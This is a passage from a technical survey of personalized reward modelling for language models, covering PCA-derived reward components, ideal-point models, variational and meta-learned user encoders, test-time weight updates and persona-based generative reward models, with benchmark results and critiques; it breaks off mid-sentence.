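*Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis* (Luo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) derives reward components from anonymous preference data. Its method, Decomposed Reward Models, subtracts the rejected response's embedding from the chosen one's in each of 550,000 preference pairs. Principal component analysis then finds the directions in which these differences vary most. Each direction becomes a component, and a response's score on it is its embedding's position along that direction. A model with 2,048-number embeddings yields 2,048 components with no further training, and the experiments use the first 100.

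To fit a user, the system computes each component's own loss Lᵢ on the user's choices and gives it a weight proportional to e^(−Lᵢ). These weights are fairly even. A component with a loss of 0.2 gets only about 1.6 times the weight of one that gives both responses the same score, which has a loss of 0.69.

In the main test, five criteria, such as humour and scientific rigour, stood in for users. With five example choices per criterion, average accuracy rose from 71% for a single reward to 90% for the principal components. However, 100 random directions reached 85% with the same weighting, so most of the gain came from having many components to choose among. With a larger base model, a single reward reached 84%, the principal components 93%, and random directions 82% or 88%, depending on how Luo and colleagues drew them.

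Like the style dimensions that Spohn and colleagues extracted, principal components reflect what varies between responses, which is not necessarily what people disagree about.

### What a component means

Learned components come without labels. Shenfeld and colleagues had GPT-4 read the responses that scored highest and lowest on each component and then name it. Names such as "Informal vs. Formal" closely matched the qualities built into the simulated users. Components learned from real data can be harder to tie to a single quality. In one of the models that Luo and colleagues decomposed, the same component best predicted both humour and user-friendliness. They did not inspect the components one by one, and they warn that some could capture harmful preferences.

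Choices alone can't determine the components, because different sets of components can give identical predictions. In the worked example, we can replace the two components with half their sum and half their difference. P then scores (1, 1) and Q scores (1, −1). The user with weights (0.8, 0.2) gets the new weights (1, 0.6), and the rewards are still 1.6 and 0.4. Multiplying the components by any invertible matrix and the weights by its inverse likewise leaves the rewards unchanged.

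Convex weights rule out some of these alternatives but not all. If every user has weights of either (0.8, 0.2) or (0.2, 0.8), a model could treat those two types of user as the components and fit the choices just as well. A developer who wants controls that users can understand therefore needs further evidence, such as labels for the qualities.

### Preferences that a weighted sum misses

If length is a component, the reward rises without limit as answers get longer when the weight is positive and falls when it is negative, so no weight suits a user who wants about 150 words and dislikes both 20 and 600.

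Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *PAL*, handle such cases with ideal points, an idea that psychologists have used since 1950. A network f places each response at a point in a space, and the user has a preferred location in the same space. The closer the response is to that location, the higher its reward:

r_u(x, y) = −‖f(x, y) − f(a_u)‖², where a_u = w₁p₁ + … + w_K p_K

The points p₁ to p_K are prototypes shared by all users, and each user's weights are nonnegative and sum to one. A second version of PAL drops the distance and lets the preferred location depend on the prompt. Its reward is linear in the user's weights, and Bose and colleagues point out that this makes it a special case of LoRe.

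The distance version can also be written as a weighted sum. If a user prefers length a, the reward of an answer of length L is −(L − a)² = −L² + 2aL − a². The last term is the same for every answer, so it cancels out of the reward gap. The remaining components are L², which has the same weight for every user, and L, whose weight depends on the user. An ordinary factorized reward can therefore also represent a preferred length if training produces a component for squared length.

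Preferences for combinations of qualities are harder to represent. A user might like jokes in short answers but not in long ones. If humour and brevity each score 0 or 1, the rewards of (1, 1) and (0, 0) always add up to the same total as those of (1, 0) and (0, 1), so no weights can put both of the answers this user likes above both of the others. The network could learn a separate component for jokes in short answers, but only if enough people in the training data care about them. Alice, who wanted jargon when studying and plain words in an emergency, poses the same problem because her weights can't change with the prompt, although the components can.

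There is theoretical evidence that PAL can learn from few choices. Chen and colleagues proved that, in a simplified version with a linear f, the number of choices needed from each user grows with the number of prototypes and not with the size of the embedding. The guarantee requires that the shared parts be learned from a large pool of other users.

In a test on summaries of Reddit posts, PAL reached an accuracy of 91.6% on unseen users, given 10 choices from each. An earlier personalized method, which treated all unseen users alike, reached about 55%. The preferences in this test were artificial, though. Most users always preferred the longer summary and the rest always preferred the shorter one, so PAL only had to infer from 10 choices which of two groups a user belonged to. PAL also fails for users who lie outside the range of its prototypes. For instance, no weighted average of prototypes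 at 100 and 300 words can represent a user who prefers 500.

### Uncertainty about the weights

The methods so far use a single estimate of a user's weights, whether it rests on three choices or three hundred. Lee and colleagues instead represent each user by a normal distribution, in a method called variational reward factorization. An encoder, a network that reads preference pairs, turns the i-th pair into a mean μᵢ and a variance σᵢ². The system combines them so that more certain pairs count for more:

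μ_u = Σ(μᵢ/σᵢ²) / Σ(1/σᵢ²) and σ_u² = 1 / Σ(1/σᵢ²)

The user and each component have distributions in the same space. The user's weight on a component rises as the user's distribution and the component's get closer in both mean and spread.

The training loss then shrinks the reward gap for pairs on which the components conflict. For the user with weights (0.8, 0.2), P is ahead of Q by 2 on the first component and behind by 2 on the second. The weighted average gap is 1.2, and the weighted variance is 0.8 × 0.8² + 0.2 × 3.2² = 2.56. The loss divides 1.2 by √(1 + π × 2.56/8), or about 1.42, which gives 0.85. This lowers the predicted chance of choosing P from 77% to 70%.

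The 2.56 reflects only a limited kind of uncertainty, because it depends on the weights and scores but not on how many choices support them. Someone whose mixed tastes are well established gets the same discount as someone whose weights are a guess. The variance σ_u² does depend on the number of choices, but it shrinks with every new pair, even one that contradicts the others.

On unseen PRISM users, the method's reward accuracy was 61.6%, compared with 60.2% for a global reward model. The predicted probabilities improved more clearly, with the average difference between the predicted chance of a choice and how often it occurred falling from 8.4 to 2.7 percentage points across all PRISM users.

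LoRe did much worse in these tests than in its own. Its accuracy on unseen PRISM users was 59.7%, no better than the global model, and on PersonalLLM, a dataset of simulated users, both LoRe and PReF fell below the global model for unseen users. The global model's accuracy on PRISM was similar in the two studies, so a stronger baseline does not explain why LoRe's ten-point lead disappeared. The setups did differ, because Lee and colleagues retrained a small language model in full instead of fitting a linear map to a larger model's embeddings. Still, their result fits better than LoRe's original one with Eldagla and colleagues' finding that individual terms added nothing reliable on PRISM. Other comparisons of personalized and global rewards have also given mixed results.

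### Which users to recruit

Components can reflect only the tastes of the people in the training data. Suppose that every training user has weights (0.8, 0.2). Training could wrongly score P as (1, 4) instead of (2, 0), and these users' choices would not reveal the mistake because both scores give a reward of 1.6. For a new user with weights (0.2, 0.8), the model would then calculate a reward of 3.4 for P and 1.6 for Q, and predict an 86% chance that the user picks P, when the true chance is 23%. Adding a few training users with different weights could have prevented this error, but adding even a thousand with the same weights would not.

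In *Personalized Alignment Revisited*, Kang (2026) looks for the exact condition under which a population is varied enough. In each round, one user from a fixed group sends a prompt, sees several responses sampled from the policy and picks one. The system then refits the components and weights to all the choices so far and updates the policy. A round's regret is the reward lost by taking the response the current estimate ranks first instead of the user's true favourite. If regret is bounded, its total over all rounds never passes a fixed limit. If it is logarithmic, the total keeps growing, but so slowly that it increases as much between rounds 1,000 and 1,000,000 as it did in the first 1,000.

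The theorem relies on several assumptions:

- There are finitely many users, and each one's reward is exactly a weighted sum of shared components.
- Choices follow the Bradley-Terry model, or its extension to more than two responses.
- The set of candidate models includes the true one and is compact (roughly, closed and bounded), and rewards vary continuously.
- For every user and prompt, the best response beats all others by at least some fixed gap.

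To define diversity, let G be the average of w_u w_uᵀ over all users. Suppose a model has almost correct user weights, but its components are wrong by d(x, y). The wrong components cause an error of w_u · d in user u's reward, and the average of the squared error over users is dᵀGd. The population is diverse enough if the average of dᵀGd over prompts and responses stays above a fixed positive number for every such model that would cause regret, however close its weights are to the true ones.

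A simpler condition that guarantees this is that G has full rank, which means the users' weights together span every dimension of the component space. In the example, the error in P's scores was d = (−1, 4), and 0.8 × (−1) + 0.2 × 4 = 0, so the training users could not reveal it. Adding users with weights (0.2, 0.8) gives G full rank. With ten components, full rank requires ten users whose weights are linearly independent, meaning no user's weights are a linear combination of the others'.

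The proof that diversity is sufficient starts from the fixed gap, which means that a wrong model causes either no regret or at least a certain minimum. With diversity, any model that causes regret predicts users' choices worse than the true model by a fixed margin. The probability that such a model still fits the data best therefore falls exponentially with the number of rounds, so total expected regret is finite.

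A similar argument applies when choices are collected in advance on responses from the reference model. After n choices, the expected regret is at most C · e^(−cn) for some constants C and c, so about (1/c) · log(C/ε) choices are enough to bring it down to ε. This sample complexity is logarithmic, meaning that each tenfold reduction in regret requires the same number of additional choices.

To show that diversity is necessary, Kang argues that without it, two models exist that predict almost the same choices but recommend different responses. Telling them apart takes so much evidence that any learner in a broad class has at least logarithmic regret.

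The necessity result seems to conflict with the theorem's own assumptions. If using the wrong components barely changes any user's reward, and the weights are almost correct, the rewards are almost correct too. Given a fixed gap between the best response and the rest, almost correct rewards still put the best response first, so there is no regret. The assumptions therefore appear to guarantee diversity, so the lower bound would apply to no cases. Indeed, the theorem on choices collected in advance does not list diversity among its conditions. Kang's simulations don't resolve the conflict because they include no population designed to lack diversity.

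The theorem also covers regret only for users in the training data, and errors that affect none of their rewards cannot increase their regret. In the example, the person who got the wrong answer was a new user. The better reason to recruit varied users is to serve new users well.

Barreto and colleagues address that case with a bound on how far a model's average loss on the training data can be from its average loss over the whole population. For a fixed model, with m people making n comparisons each, the difference is, with probability 1 − δ, at most

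(1/(3m)) · [k + √(k² + 18km(V_within/n + V_between))], where k = ln(2/δ)

V_within measures how much the loss varies across one person's comparisons, and V_between measures how much the average loss varies from person to person. Collecting more comparisons from each person reduces only V_within's contribution to the bound. For example, with invented values of 0.05 for V_within and 0.01 for V_between, the bound at 95% confidence is 0.043 when 100 people make 100 comparisons each. Unlimited comparisons from the same 100 people lower it only to 0.042, while spreading the original 10,000 comparisons over 1,000 people lowers it to 0.012.

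Following the formula literally would mean asking each person for only one comparison, which would leave each person's own weights almost unknown. A sensible plan is to recruit many people and ask each of them several questions. They should differ in taste, which differences in age or nationality don't guarantee. People from ten countries who all weigh the components alike add no new direction. PReF also needs several people to judge the same responses. PRISM's users rarely did, so Shenfeld and colleagues had to fill in the missing judgements with simulated ones, although LoRe can use the data as it is.

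Chen and colleagues warn that a strict scoring rubric produces uniform data, because raters apply the rubric's criteria instead of their own. On an existing dataset of preferences between images, PAL could beat earlier reward models while using only a single prototype, which gives every user the same reward.

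## Inferring an unfamiliar user's preferences from a few comparisons

A new user might answer 5 to 20 comparisons before losing patience, and the system has to turn those answers into a reward without retraining the whole model. Because people sometimes contradict themselves, even a perfect model of a person might predict only about 80% of that person's choices. An answer that reliable carries at most 0.28 bits, and it takes one bit to tell two equally common types of user apart. Five answers carry at most 1.4 bits, too few to separate three equally common types reliably. Twenty carry at most 5.6 bits, enough to separate about 47.

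Methods for this task use data from the training users to learn which tastes are common and how they show up in choices. A few answers from a new user can then indicate which of these tastes the user shares. One method fits the user's weights on shared components. Others replace the fitting with a single pass through a network, start the fitting from a better point, or store the user's choices in the reward model itself.

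### Variational Preference Learning

Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, replaced the fitting with an encoder. Their method, VPL for short, computes a reward in five steps:

1. A language model turns each prompt and response into an embedding.
2. A small network condenses the two embeddings in each preference pair into one summary.
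3. An attention layer merges the summaries and outputs a mean μ and a variance σ² for every number in the user vector z.
4. The system draws z from the normal distribution with that mean and variance.
5. Another network takes z and the embedding of a new response, and outputs the reward r(x, y, z).

This reward need not be a weighted sum, so it can represent a taste for jokes in short answers but not in long ones.

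In training, the encoder reads some of a user's pairs, and the reward network predicts other choices by the same user. Training maximizes

E[log σ(r(x, y⁺, z) − r(x, y⁻, z))] − β · KL(q(z | pairs) ‖ p(z))

The expectation is the usual Bradley-Terry objective, with z as an extra input. The KL divergence measures how far the encoder's distribution q is from the prior p, a normal distribution that represents an unknown user. If z is a single number, p is a standard normal, and q is a normal with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the divergence is ½(μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²). That is 0 at μ = 0 and σ = 1, and 0.82 at μ = 1 and σ = 0.5. Moving q away from the prior therefore improves the overall objective only if predictions improve enough to outweigh the increase in divergence, so q should stay spread out when there is little evidence about a user.

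The main language test used UltraFeedback, a public dataset in which GPT-4 rated responses on several qualities. One simulated user always chose the more helpful response and another the more honest one. Poddar and colleagues kept only the pairs on which the two disagreed, so a global reward model could do no better than guess. Given eight pairs from the user, VPL reached a reward accuracy of 75% with GPT-2, a small language model, and 76% with the larger Llama 2. With four types of user, VPL reached 61%, compared with 53% for a global model.

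The two-user test is easy because a single answer is enough to identify a user when the two always disagree. The pairs shown to the encoder also came from a fixed pool of at most 100 questions, so it could learn during training what each answer meant. The paper's settings list β as 0 for these runs, which removes the KL penalty. These runs therefore did not test whether the penalty helps, and nothing in the loss made the variance reflect the amount of evidence.

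VPL has not beaten a global model on unseen PRISM users. In *One Adapts to Any*, Cai, Li and colleagues (2026) measured 64.0% for VPL and 64.2% for the global model. Lee and colleagues measured 58.8% and 60.2%, respectively.

### Putting users on one scale

Reward gaps of 10 and 20 both predict a near-certain choice, so choices provide little information about the size of a large gap. VPL's rewards can therefore be much larger for one user vector than for another. This doesn't affect how the system ranks responses for one person, but when one policy trains on everyone's rewards, the users with the largest rewards have the most influence on it.

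Poddar and colleagues replace each reward with the average probability that the response would beat others for the same user:

r_scaled(x, y, z) = average over y′ of σ(r(x, y, z) − r(x, y′, z))

Suppose three responses have rewards of 0, 1 and 2 for one user and 0, 10 and 20 for another. The gap between best and worst is ten times as large for the second user. If we replace each reward with the average probability that the user prefers that response to each of the other two, the gaps become 0.61 and almost 1. This scaled reward is in effect each user's own Borda count, so it keeps the ranking but loses most of the information about how strongly the user prefers one response to another. The scaling improved policies in simulated robot tasks, but the language experiments measured only reward accuracy, which it can't change.

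### Choosing which questions to ask

Since answers are scarce, it pays to ask questions that separate users. VPL looks for questions with high mutual information between the answer and the user vector:

I = H(answer) − E[H(answer | z)]

H is entropy, the uncertainty about the answer, measured in bits. With two equally common types of user, a question that everyone answers alike gives 0 bits of information about the user's type, and one on which the types always disagree gives 1 bit. If 80% of one type and 20% of the other choose response P, the question gives 0.28 bits. A question on which both types are evenly split also gives 0 bits, even though nobody can predict the answer.

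Poddar and colleagues sample many candidate sets of questions and keep the most informative set. They do this once, after training, so every new user gets the same short questionnaire. In simulated robot tasks, about two chosen questions worked as well as about eight random ones, although elsewhere the paper reports that selection halves the number of questions needed. They did not test this selection method on language tasks.

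*Efficient Personalization of Generative User Interfaces* (2026), which deals with screen designs instead of text, describes a method that, like PReF, chooses each question based on the user's earlier answers, which a fixed questionnaire can't do. The method estimates the probability that the new user resembles each training user, updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule after each answer, and asks the question with the highest expected information gain. In the 80/20 example, choosing P raises the probability of the first type from 50% to 80%. Choosing P again on a similar question raises it to 94%, while choosing the other response returns it to 50%.

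The questions can also be about the task at hand. In *Inference-Time Personalized Alignment with a Few User Preference Queries* (2025), the user types a prompt and then compares candidate responses until the system has enough evidence to pick one. Every comparison is relevant to the prompt, but the user has to make them before getting a final response.

### Posterior collapse

*Swap-Guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kim and Kim, 2026) found that VPL often learns to ignore the user vector, z. This failure is called posterior collapse (a posterior is a distribution updated by evidence). Early in training, z is mostly noise, so the reward network can lower its loss faster by relying on the response alone. Once it does, the encoder's output no longer improves the predictions, but the KL penalty still applies. The encoder then minimizes that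 penalty by outputting the prior for every user, which leaves a global reward model with some unused parts.

Collapse shows up in several ways:

- Reversing all of a user's choices leaves the encoder's output unchanged.
- Replacing z with random noise from the prior makes no difference to the predictions.
- The user vector has no active units, meaning numbers whose mean varies noticeably between users.
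- Reward accuracy matches that of a global model.

Kim and Kim ran VPL on UltraFeedback data with four types of user, using two Llama 3 models and three values of β. VPL had no active units in any of the six settings. With the smaller model, its accuracy was 57.0%, compared with 57.1% for a global reward model.

The encoder's vector can have many active units, and so vary between users, without helping to predict their choices. With two types of user and the same small model, one setting had 88% of its units active, but its accuracy was 62.4%, about the same as the global model's 62.3%.

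### Training on reversed pairs

On a simpler dataset about pets, where VPL did work, Kim and Kim noticed a regularity. Reversing every pair creates an imaginary user with the opposite tastes. The encoder gave this user a mean with the opposite sign and nearly the same variance. Their method, Swap-guided Preference Learning (SPL), trains the encoder to behave this way by adding the loss

½(1 + cos(μ, μ_swap)) + η · ½(1 − cos(ℓ, ℓ_swap))

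Here ℓ is the logarithm of the variance, and "swap" marks the output for the reversed pairs. The cosine is 1 for vectors that point the same way and −1 for opposite ones. The loss is therefore 0 when the means are opposite and the log-variances point the same way. An encoder that ignores the choices and gives both users the same nonzero mean gets the maximum penalty on the means.

SPL also shifts and rescales z twice, so that its distribution, initially normal, can take a more complicated form. The shift depends only on information that changes sign when the pairs are reversed, and the rescaling depends only on information that stays the same. SPL then uses z to scale and shift the numbers in the response's embedding, whereas VPL concatenates z with the embedding.

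With four types of user, SPL reached 61.6% accuracy on the smaller model and 62.2% on the larger one, compared with 57.0% and 57.1% for VPL. With two types, the gain was about one percentage point. SPL took less than 2% more computing time to train.

Removing the loss on reversed pairs lowered accuracy by three points on the smaller model but only 0.1 points on the larger one, where the other two changes were enough to prevent collapse. However, the reshaping step also uses reversed pairs, and replacing it with an ordinary version lowered accuracy on both models.

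### Learning a good starting point

Cai and colleagues keep the weighted sum of shared components and the gradient fitting, but learn where the fitting should start. Their method, Meta Reward Modeling (MRM), treats each training user as a rehearsal for meeting a new one. It alternates between two loops:

- **Inner loop:** start from shared weights w₀ and take one gradient step on a tenth of the user's pairs, which gives w_u = w₀ − α∇L(w₀).
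- **Outer loop:** measure the loss of w_u on the user's other pairs, then adjust w₀ and the components to reduce it.

The best w₀ is thus the one from which a single step helps users most, and it may differ from the weights that best suit the average user. For a new user, the system runs only the inner loop.

The outer loop also gives more weight to users whose loss L stays high after the inner step. It multiplies each loss by σ((L − τ)/γ), where τ is the median loss and γ is 0.5. If the median is 0.7, a user with a loss of 1.2 gets a weight of 0.73 and one with a loss of 0.2 gets 0.27.

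MRM's accuracy on unseen PRISM users was 64.9%, compared with 64.2% for a global model trained on the same embeddings. On summaries of Reddit posts, with 50 pairs from each unseen user, it was 69.0%, compared with 67.8%. Personalization itself probably contributed little, since Cai and colleagues report that two components did only slightly better than one. With one component, a user's weight only scales the reward, so all users get the same ranking unless a weight is negative.

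Among unseen PRISM users, the tenth with the lowest accuracy averaged 37.9%, up from 37.2% without the extra weight on difficult users. Chance alone could produce an average this low. If the true accuracy were 65% for every user and each had ten test pairs, the lowest tenth would still average about 37%, so the result is not evidence that the model predicts the opposite of what some group of users prefers.

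### Putting the pairs in the prompt

A simpler option is to put the user's pairs in the reward model's prompt, labelled "chosen" and "rejected", and let the model infer the user's preferences. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Using Context Is Not Enough*, tested whether reward models trained this way use these labels. They swapped labels so that the pairs implied the opposite preference on the test question, without changing the text of the responses. A model that used the labels should then have changed its prediction, but only 14% of previously correct predictions changed.

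On the data with two types of user, adding comparison pairs to the prompt raised accuracy on the training examples from 48% to 97% for one model and from 50% to almost 100% for the other. Accuracy on new examples was only 53% and 52%, so the models had mostly memorized the training examples. Wang and colleagues suspect that the models relied on shortcuts, such as which questions appeared in the prompt.

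Explicitly instructing one of the models to use the labels didn't reliably help. The share of predictions that changed rose from 7% to 9% with two types of user but fell from 21% to 8% with four. These models had only 0.5 and 1 billion parameters, though, and larger ones may use the labels better.

### Writing the pairs into temporary weights

Wang and colleagues' alternative, Preference-Aligned Test-Time Training (P-TTT), stores the pairs as a temporary change to the reward model's parameters. It alters one weight matrix W in every sixth layer. Let k⁺ and k⁻ be the numbers that enter W at the end of the chosen and the rejected response. Each pair then changes W as follows:

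W ← W + η · v(k⁺ − k⁻)ᵀ

The vector v is a direction derived from the part of the model that outputs the reward. When the model scores a new response whose numbers are k, the change adds ηv, multiplied by the dot product (k⁺ − k⁻) · k, to the layer's output. Suppose the chosen response has k⁺ = (1, 0) and the rejected one has k⁻ = (0, 1). A new response with k = (0.8, 0.2) then gets a multiplier of 0.6, and one with k = (0.2, 0.8) gets −0.6, so responses that resemble the chosen one gain reward.

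Swapping the labels reverses the sign of the change, so the labels always affect the model. In the label-swapping test, 78% of P-TTT's correct predictions changed. The rest can stay the same because a prediction changes only if the change outweighs the shared model's own ranking. The pairs no longer need to be in the prompt, and the update doesn't require calculating gradients through the network.

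Wang and colleagues compared the methods using four pairs per user. These are the reward accuracies with the 1-billion-parameter model:

| Method | Two user types | Four user types | PersonalLLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global reward model | 49.9% | 58.5% | 50.0% |
| Pairs in the prompt | 51.9% | 60.1% | 56.0% |
| VPL | 50.2% | 58.6% | 50.0% |
| SPL | 50.6% | 59.2% | 50.1% |
| MRM | 70.7% | 62.3% | 57.4% |
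| P-TTT | 74.5% | 64.6% | 62.5% |

VPL's 25-point advantage with two types of user disappeared, and SPL did little better. The encoders received half as many pairs as in VPL's original test, and the language models were different, but Wang and colleagues did not isolate the cause.

P-TTT's lead is convincing for simulated users, but the comparison included no real people, and there is little evidence yet about unfamiliar users. In the UltraFeedback data, the same types of user appear in training and testing. Only 20 of the 120 PersonalLLM users were unseen, and the reported accuracy combines their choices with those of seen users.

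### Pairs, computing time and conflicting choices

Accuracy falls when a user gives fewer pairs, but no method has a clear minimum. SPL beat a global model by 4.5 points with up to eight pairs and by 1.2 points with two to four. Lee and colleagues gave their encoder between one and nine pairs from each unseen PRISM user. It led the nearest rival by the most, 1.9 points, when it had a single pair, which suggests that knowledge of other users matters most when there is little evidence about the new one. P-TTT's updates add up, so twenty consistent pairs would change W about five times as much as four. A model trained with four pairs might then adapt too strongly, but Wang and colleagues did not test larger numbers.

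All these methods first run the user's pairs through a language model. Lee and colleagues timed the step after that at 0.2 milliseconds per user for VPL and 0.6 for their own encoder, compared with 83 to 114 for methods that fit weights by repeated gradient steps. For a million users, that adds up to ten minutes or less, compared with about a day. MRM needs only one or a few gradient steps on two weights, so it should take less computation than full fitting. P-TTT took 2.4 to 4.7 seconds for 32 predictions, including the time to read the pairs. That was about 1.7 times as fast as keeping the pairs in the prompt and at least six times as fast as fine-tuning the whole model for each user. For a single user, all these delays are much shorter than the time it takes to answer the questions.

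The encoders tolerate random mistakes well. VPL still beat a global model when Poddar and colleagues reversed 25% of the user's answers. At 50%, where the answers carry no information, it did only as well as the global model. SPL's accuracy dropped only from 61.6% to 61.4% on data with 25% of the pairs reversed. This is not surprising if there are few types of user. If two types always disagree and a quarter of the answers are wrong, a majority vote over eight answers still identifies the right type 93% of the time.

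Real contradictions are harder to handle, such as when a user picks P over Q one day and Q over P the next. In P-TTT, the two updates cancel, which leaves the shared model's original ranking. Gradient fitting moves the prediction towards a tie, because the less expected choice moves the weights further. A tie is better if the user is indifferent, and the original ranking may be better if one choice was a mistake. Neither is right for someone like Alice, whose taste for jargon depends on the situation.

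## Describing the user in words for the reward model

The methods covered so far turn a user's choices into numbers that people can't interpret. A system can instead keep a written description of the user, such as "prefers short, practical answers and dislikes jokes". A language model infers the description from the user's past choices, and the reward model takes it as input along with the prompt and the responses.

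This approach suits generative reward models, which are language models that write an assessment. A program then extracts a score or a choice from the text, whereas a conventional reward model outputs a number directly. Any judge model asked to choose between two responses works this way, even without special training.

### Two personas that fit the same choices

Suppose a user has made these three choices (the example is invented):

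| Request | Chosen answer | Rejected answer |
|---|---|---|
| Getting red wine out of a shirt | Three steps, 40 words | Why wine stains cotton, 200 words |
| Using up cooked rice | One recipe, 80 words | The history of fried rice, 300 words |
| Fixing a slow router | What to unplug and when, 30 words | How routers pick a channel, 250 words |

One language model might describe the user as a busy parent who wants short answers. Another might describe the same user as a practical person who wants instructions rather than theory. Both personas fit all three choices, because each chosen answer was shorter and more practical than the alternative.

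The user then asks about building a shed, and sees a 900-word plan and a 50-word note on why sheds rot. If the first persona is right, the user should pick the note; if the second is right, the plan. This choice would distinguish the two personas, which more choices like the first three would not do. The first persona also includes children, though there is no evidence that the user has any, and this could affect the scores of later answers about holidays or cars.

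A language model can find a reason for almost any choice. *Whose Boat Does it Float?* (2025) uses this ability to infer one persona for people who would prefer the chosen response and another for people who would prefer the rejected one. Since a model can explain either choice, a persona needs to be tested on choices it was not written to explain.

### SynthesizeMe

Ryan and colleagues built such a test into their method, SynthesizeMe, which works in four steps:

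1. **Explain the choices.** A language model reads a past prompt and its two responses, guesses which one the user preferred, and gives a reason. The system discards the reason if the guess is wrong.
2. **Check the explanations.** The system repeats this on ten random subsets of the user's choices. It tries each surviving set of explanations as a guide to choices it has held back, and keeps the set that predicts them best.
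3. **Write the persona.** The model condenses the remaining explanations and choices into a description of the user.
4. **Select examples.** The system repeats the first two steps with the persona in the prompt, and keeps the set of past choices that best predicts the held-back ones.

A judge model then reads the persona and the examples before each new comparison. The instructions for writing personas also came from a search, in which an optimizer rewrote them and picked sample personas according to how well the results predicted users' choices. Ryan and colleagues ran this search only on PRISM, but the instructions also worked on Chatbot Arena.

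The checks are weak when a user has made few choices. A guess between two responses is right half the time, so a wrong explanation often survives the first step. Users typically supply only 5 to 15 pairs for the whole procedure. If the system held back five of them and all ten sets of explanations were useless, there would be an 87% chance that at least one set got four or more right, assuming independent guesses.

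Ryan and colleagues tested the method on PersonalRewardBench, their filtered selection of choices from Chatbot Arena and PRISM. These are the reward accuracies with Llama 3.3 70B as the judge model:

| What the judge model read about the user | Chatbot Arena | PRISM |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 56.7% | 54.4% |
| Demographics | | 53.9% |
| A running list of facts, like ChatGPT's memory | 57.6% | 54.2% |
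| Persona only | 53.7% | 53.8% |
| Selected examples only | 62.0% | 57.8% |
| Persona and examples | 62.0% | 57.0% |

The full method beat plain prompting by 5.3 points on Chatbot Arena and 2.6 on PRISM. (The paper's headline gain of 4.4 points is relative to the running list.) However, all of the improvement with this model came from the examples, and the persona alone did no better than giving the model no information about the user. Personas helped the smaller Llama 3.1 8B more. With writing instructions developed on the 70B model, a persona alone raised the 8B model's accuracy on Chatbot Arena from 53.7% to 59.2%, and adding examples raised it to 61.6%.

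A global reward model fine-tuned on the two datasets scored 71.5% on Chatbot Arena and 63.5% on PRISM, much better than any of the prompted judges. Adding personas to its input raised these scores by only about half a point, well within the margin of error. Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized RewardBench*, likewise found that SynthesizeMe was only about one point better than a global reward model. Their dataset has a single question per user, so there is little to infer a persona from.

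Ryan and colleagues also compared the personas with what PRISM users had said they wanted from an AI. GPT-4o-mini judged that a persona from the 70B model strongly matched its own user's statement in 56% of cases, and a random user's statement in 46% to 47%. The personas contain some information about the individual, but much of their content would suit almost anyone.

### Training the description and the reward model together

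Nam, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Summarize User Information for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, train the model that writes the user summary instead of only prompting it. Their method, PLUS, alternates between training the reward model to predict choices from the current summaries and training the summarizer by reinforcement learning. The summarizer receives a higher reward when its summary helps the reward model score the chosen response further above the rejected one.

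In one test, each simulated user wanted to talk about either cats or dogs. For a user who always chose cats, an untrained model wrote that the user liked short, factual information and disliked detailed anecdotes. This plausibly described the chosen texts but missed the actual reason the user chose them. After training, the model identified the user's interest in cats.

On the UltraFeedback data with two types of user, PLUS reached a reward accuracy of 69.4%, compared with 59.9% for summaries from an untrained summarizer and 58.1% for a global reward model. Summaries from GPT-4o, a much larger model, gave only 59.3%, even with a larger reward model trained on them. Training only the summarizer, with the reward model fixed, gave at most 53.5%.

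On PRISM, PLUS predicted 62.9% of seen users' choices in new conversations, compared with 59.8% for a global model, but Nam and colleagues report poor accuracy on unseen users. Training rewards a summary only for helping the reward model predict choices, even if the summary is false or incomplete.

### Which descriptions helped o3

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) began *P-GenRM* with a small experiment on which kinds of user description are useful. They tested OpenAI's reasoning model o3 on a 15% sample of PRISM, adding different information about the user to its prompt. Accuracies are averages over five runs.

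| Information added to the prompt | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 62.4% |
| The user's description of their own values | 63.2% |
| Demographics | 63.3% |
| The user's ratings of qualities such as factuality | 63.6% |
| A persona that o3 inferred first | 64.0% |
| The user's instructions on how an AI should behave | 64.2% |
| Persona, instructions and ratings together | 66.2% |

Every description improved accuracy, and the combination improved it most. The ranking of the individual descriptions is uncertain. If the sample came from the 16,705 filtered PRISM pairs, it had about 2,500 pairs, and each accuracy has a standard error of about one point. The inferred persona did about as well as the user's own instructions, which is encouraging for systems that have only a user's past choices.

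### A persona and a rubric for each situation

SynthesizeMe writes one persona per user, which can't help someone like Alice, whose preferences change with the situation. P-GenRM, a generative reward model, writes a new description for every request. It reads the request, three of the user's past choices and any stated wishes, and then produces what Zhang and colleagues call an evaluation chain:

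1. a persona for the current situation
2. a scoring rubric, which lists criteria and gives each one a weight
3. an assessment of each response against the criteria
4. a total score for each response

The paper shows two analyses that a model wrote for the same PRISM user by following this procedure. For a request to recommend music, the model gave 30 of 100 points to helpfulness, 20 to factual accuracy and 10 to creativity. For a question about moral responsibility, it dropped creativity as a separate criterion and gave 15 points to philosophical engagement. Yet helpfulness, accuracy and fluency together received 65 points in the first rubric and 75 in the second. Nearly everyone wants these qualities, so much of each rubric would apply to any user.

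Training has three stages:

- **Imitation.** OpenAI's o3 wrote evaluation chains from users' choices and stated wishes. Zhang and colleagues filtered the chains and trained a Llama model to imitate the rest.
- **Reinforcement learning.** The model now had to infer the stated wishes from past choices. It earned 1 point for scoring the chosen response higher, and up to 0.5 for an evaluation that, according to a judge model, covered the user's wishes.
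- **Difficult pairs.** The share of hard comparisons gradually increased, and only the correctness of the final choice earned a reward.

With the 8B model, accuracy on Chatbot Arena rose from 56.4% before training to 66.8%, 71.1% and 72.7% after the successive stages. On PRISM it rose from 52.0% to 57.1%, 63.8% and 65.3%. Removing the reward for covering the user's wishes lowered accuracy by about one point, so most of the gain from reinforcement learning came from rewarding correct predictions.

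### Pooling several evaluations

A generative reward model can write a different evaluation each time it runs. P-GenRM uses this variation to score a response under several hypotheses about the user, then averages the scores. It also uses the preferences of similar users, much as recommender systems do.

To find similar users, the system converts the written preference analyses into embeddings and sorts them into 50 clusters. Each user prototype starts as the centre of a cluster. Training then adjusts the prototype so that, combined with a user's relevant past choices, it helps predict which response the user will choose. Penalties keep the prototype close to the centre of its cluster. For a new user, the system finds the nearest prototype and selects the most similar users around it.

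If it writes m evaluations for the user and n based on similar users' preferences, the final score of a response is

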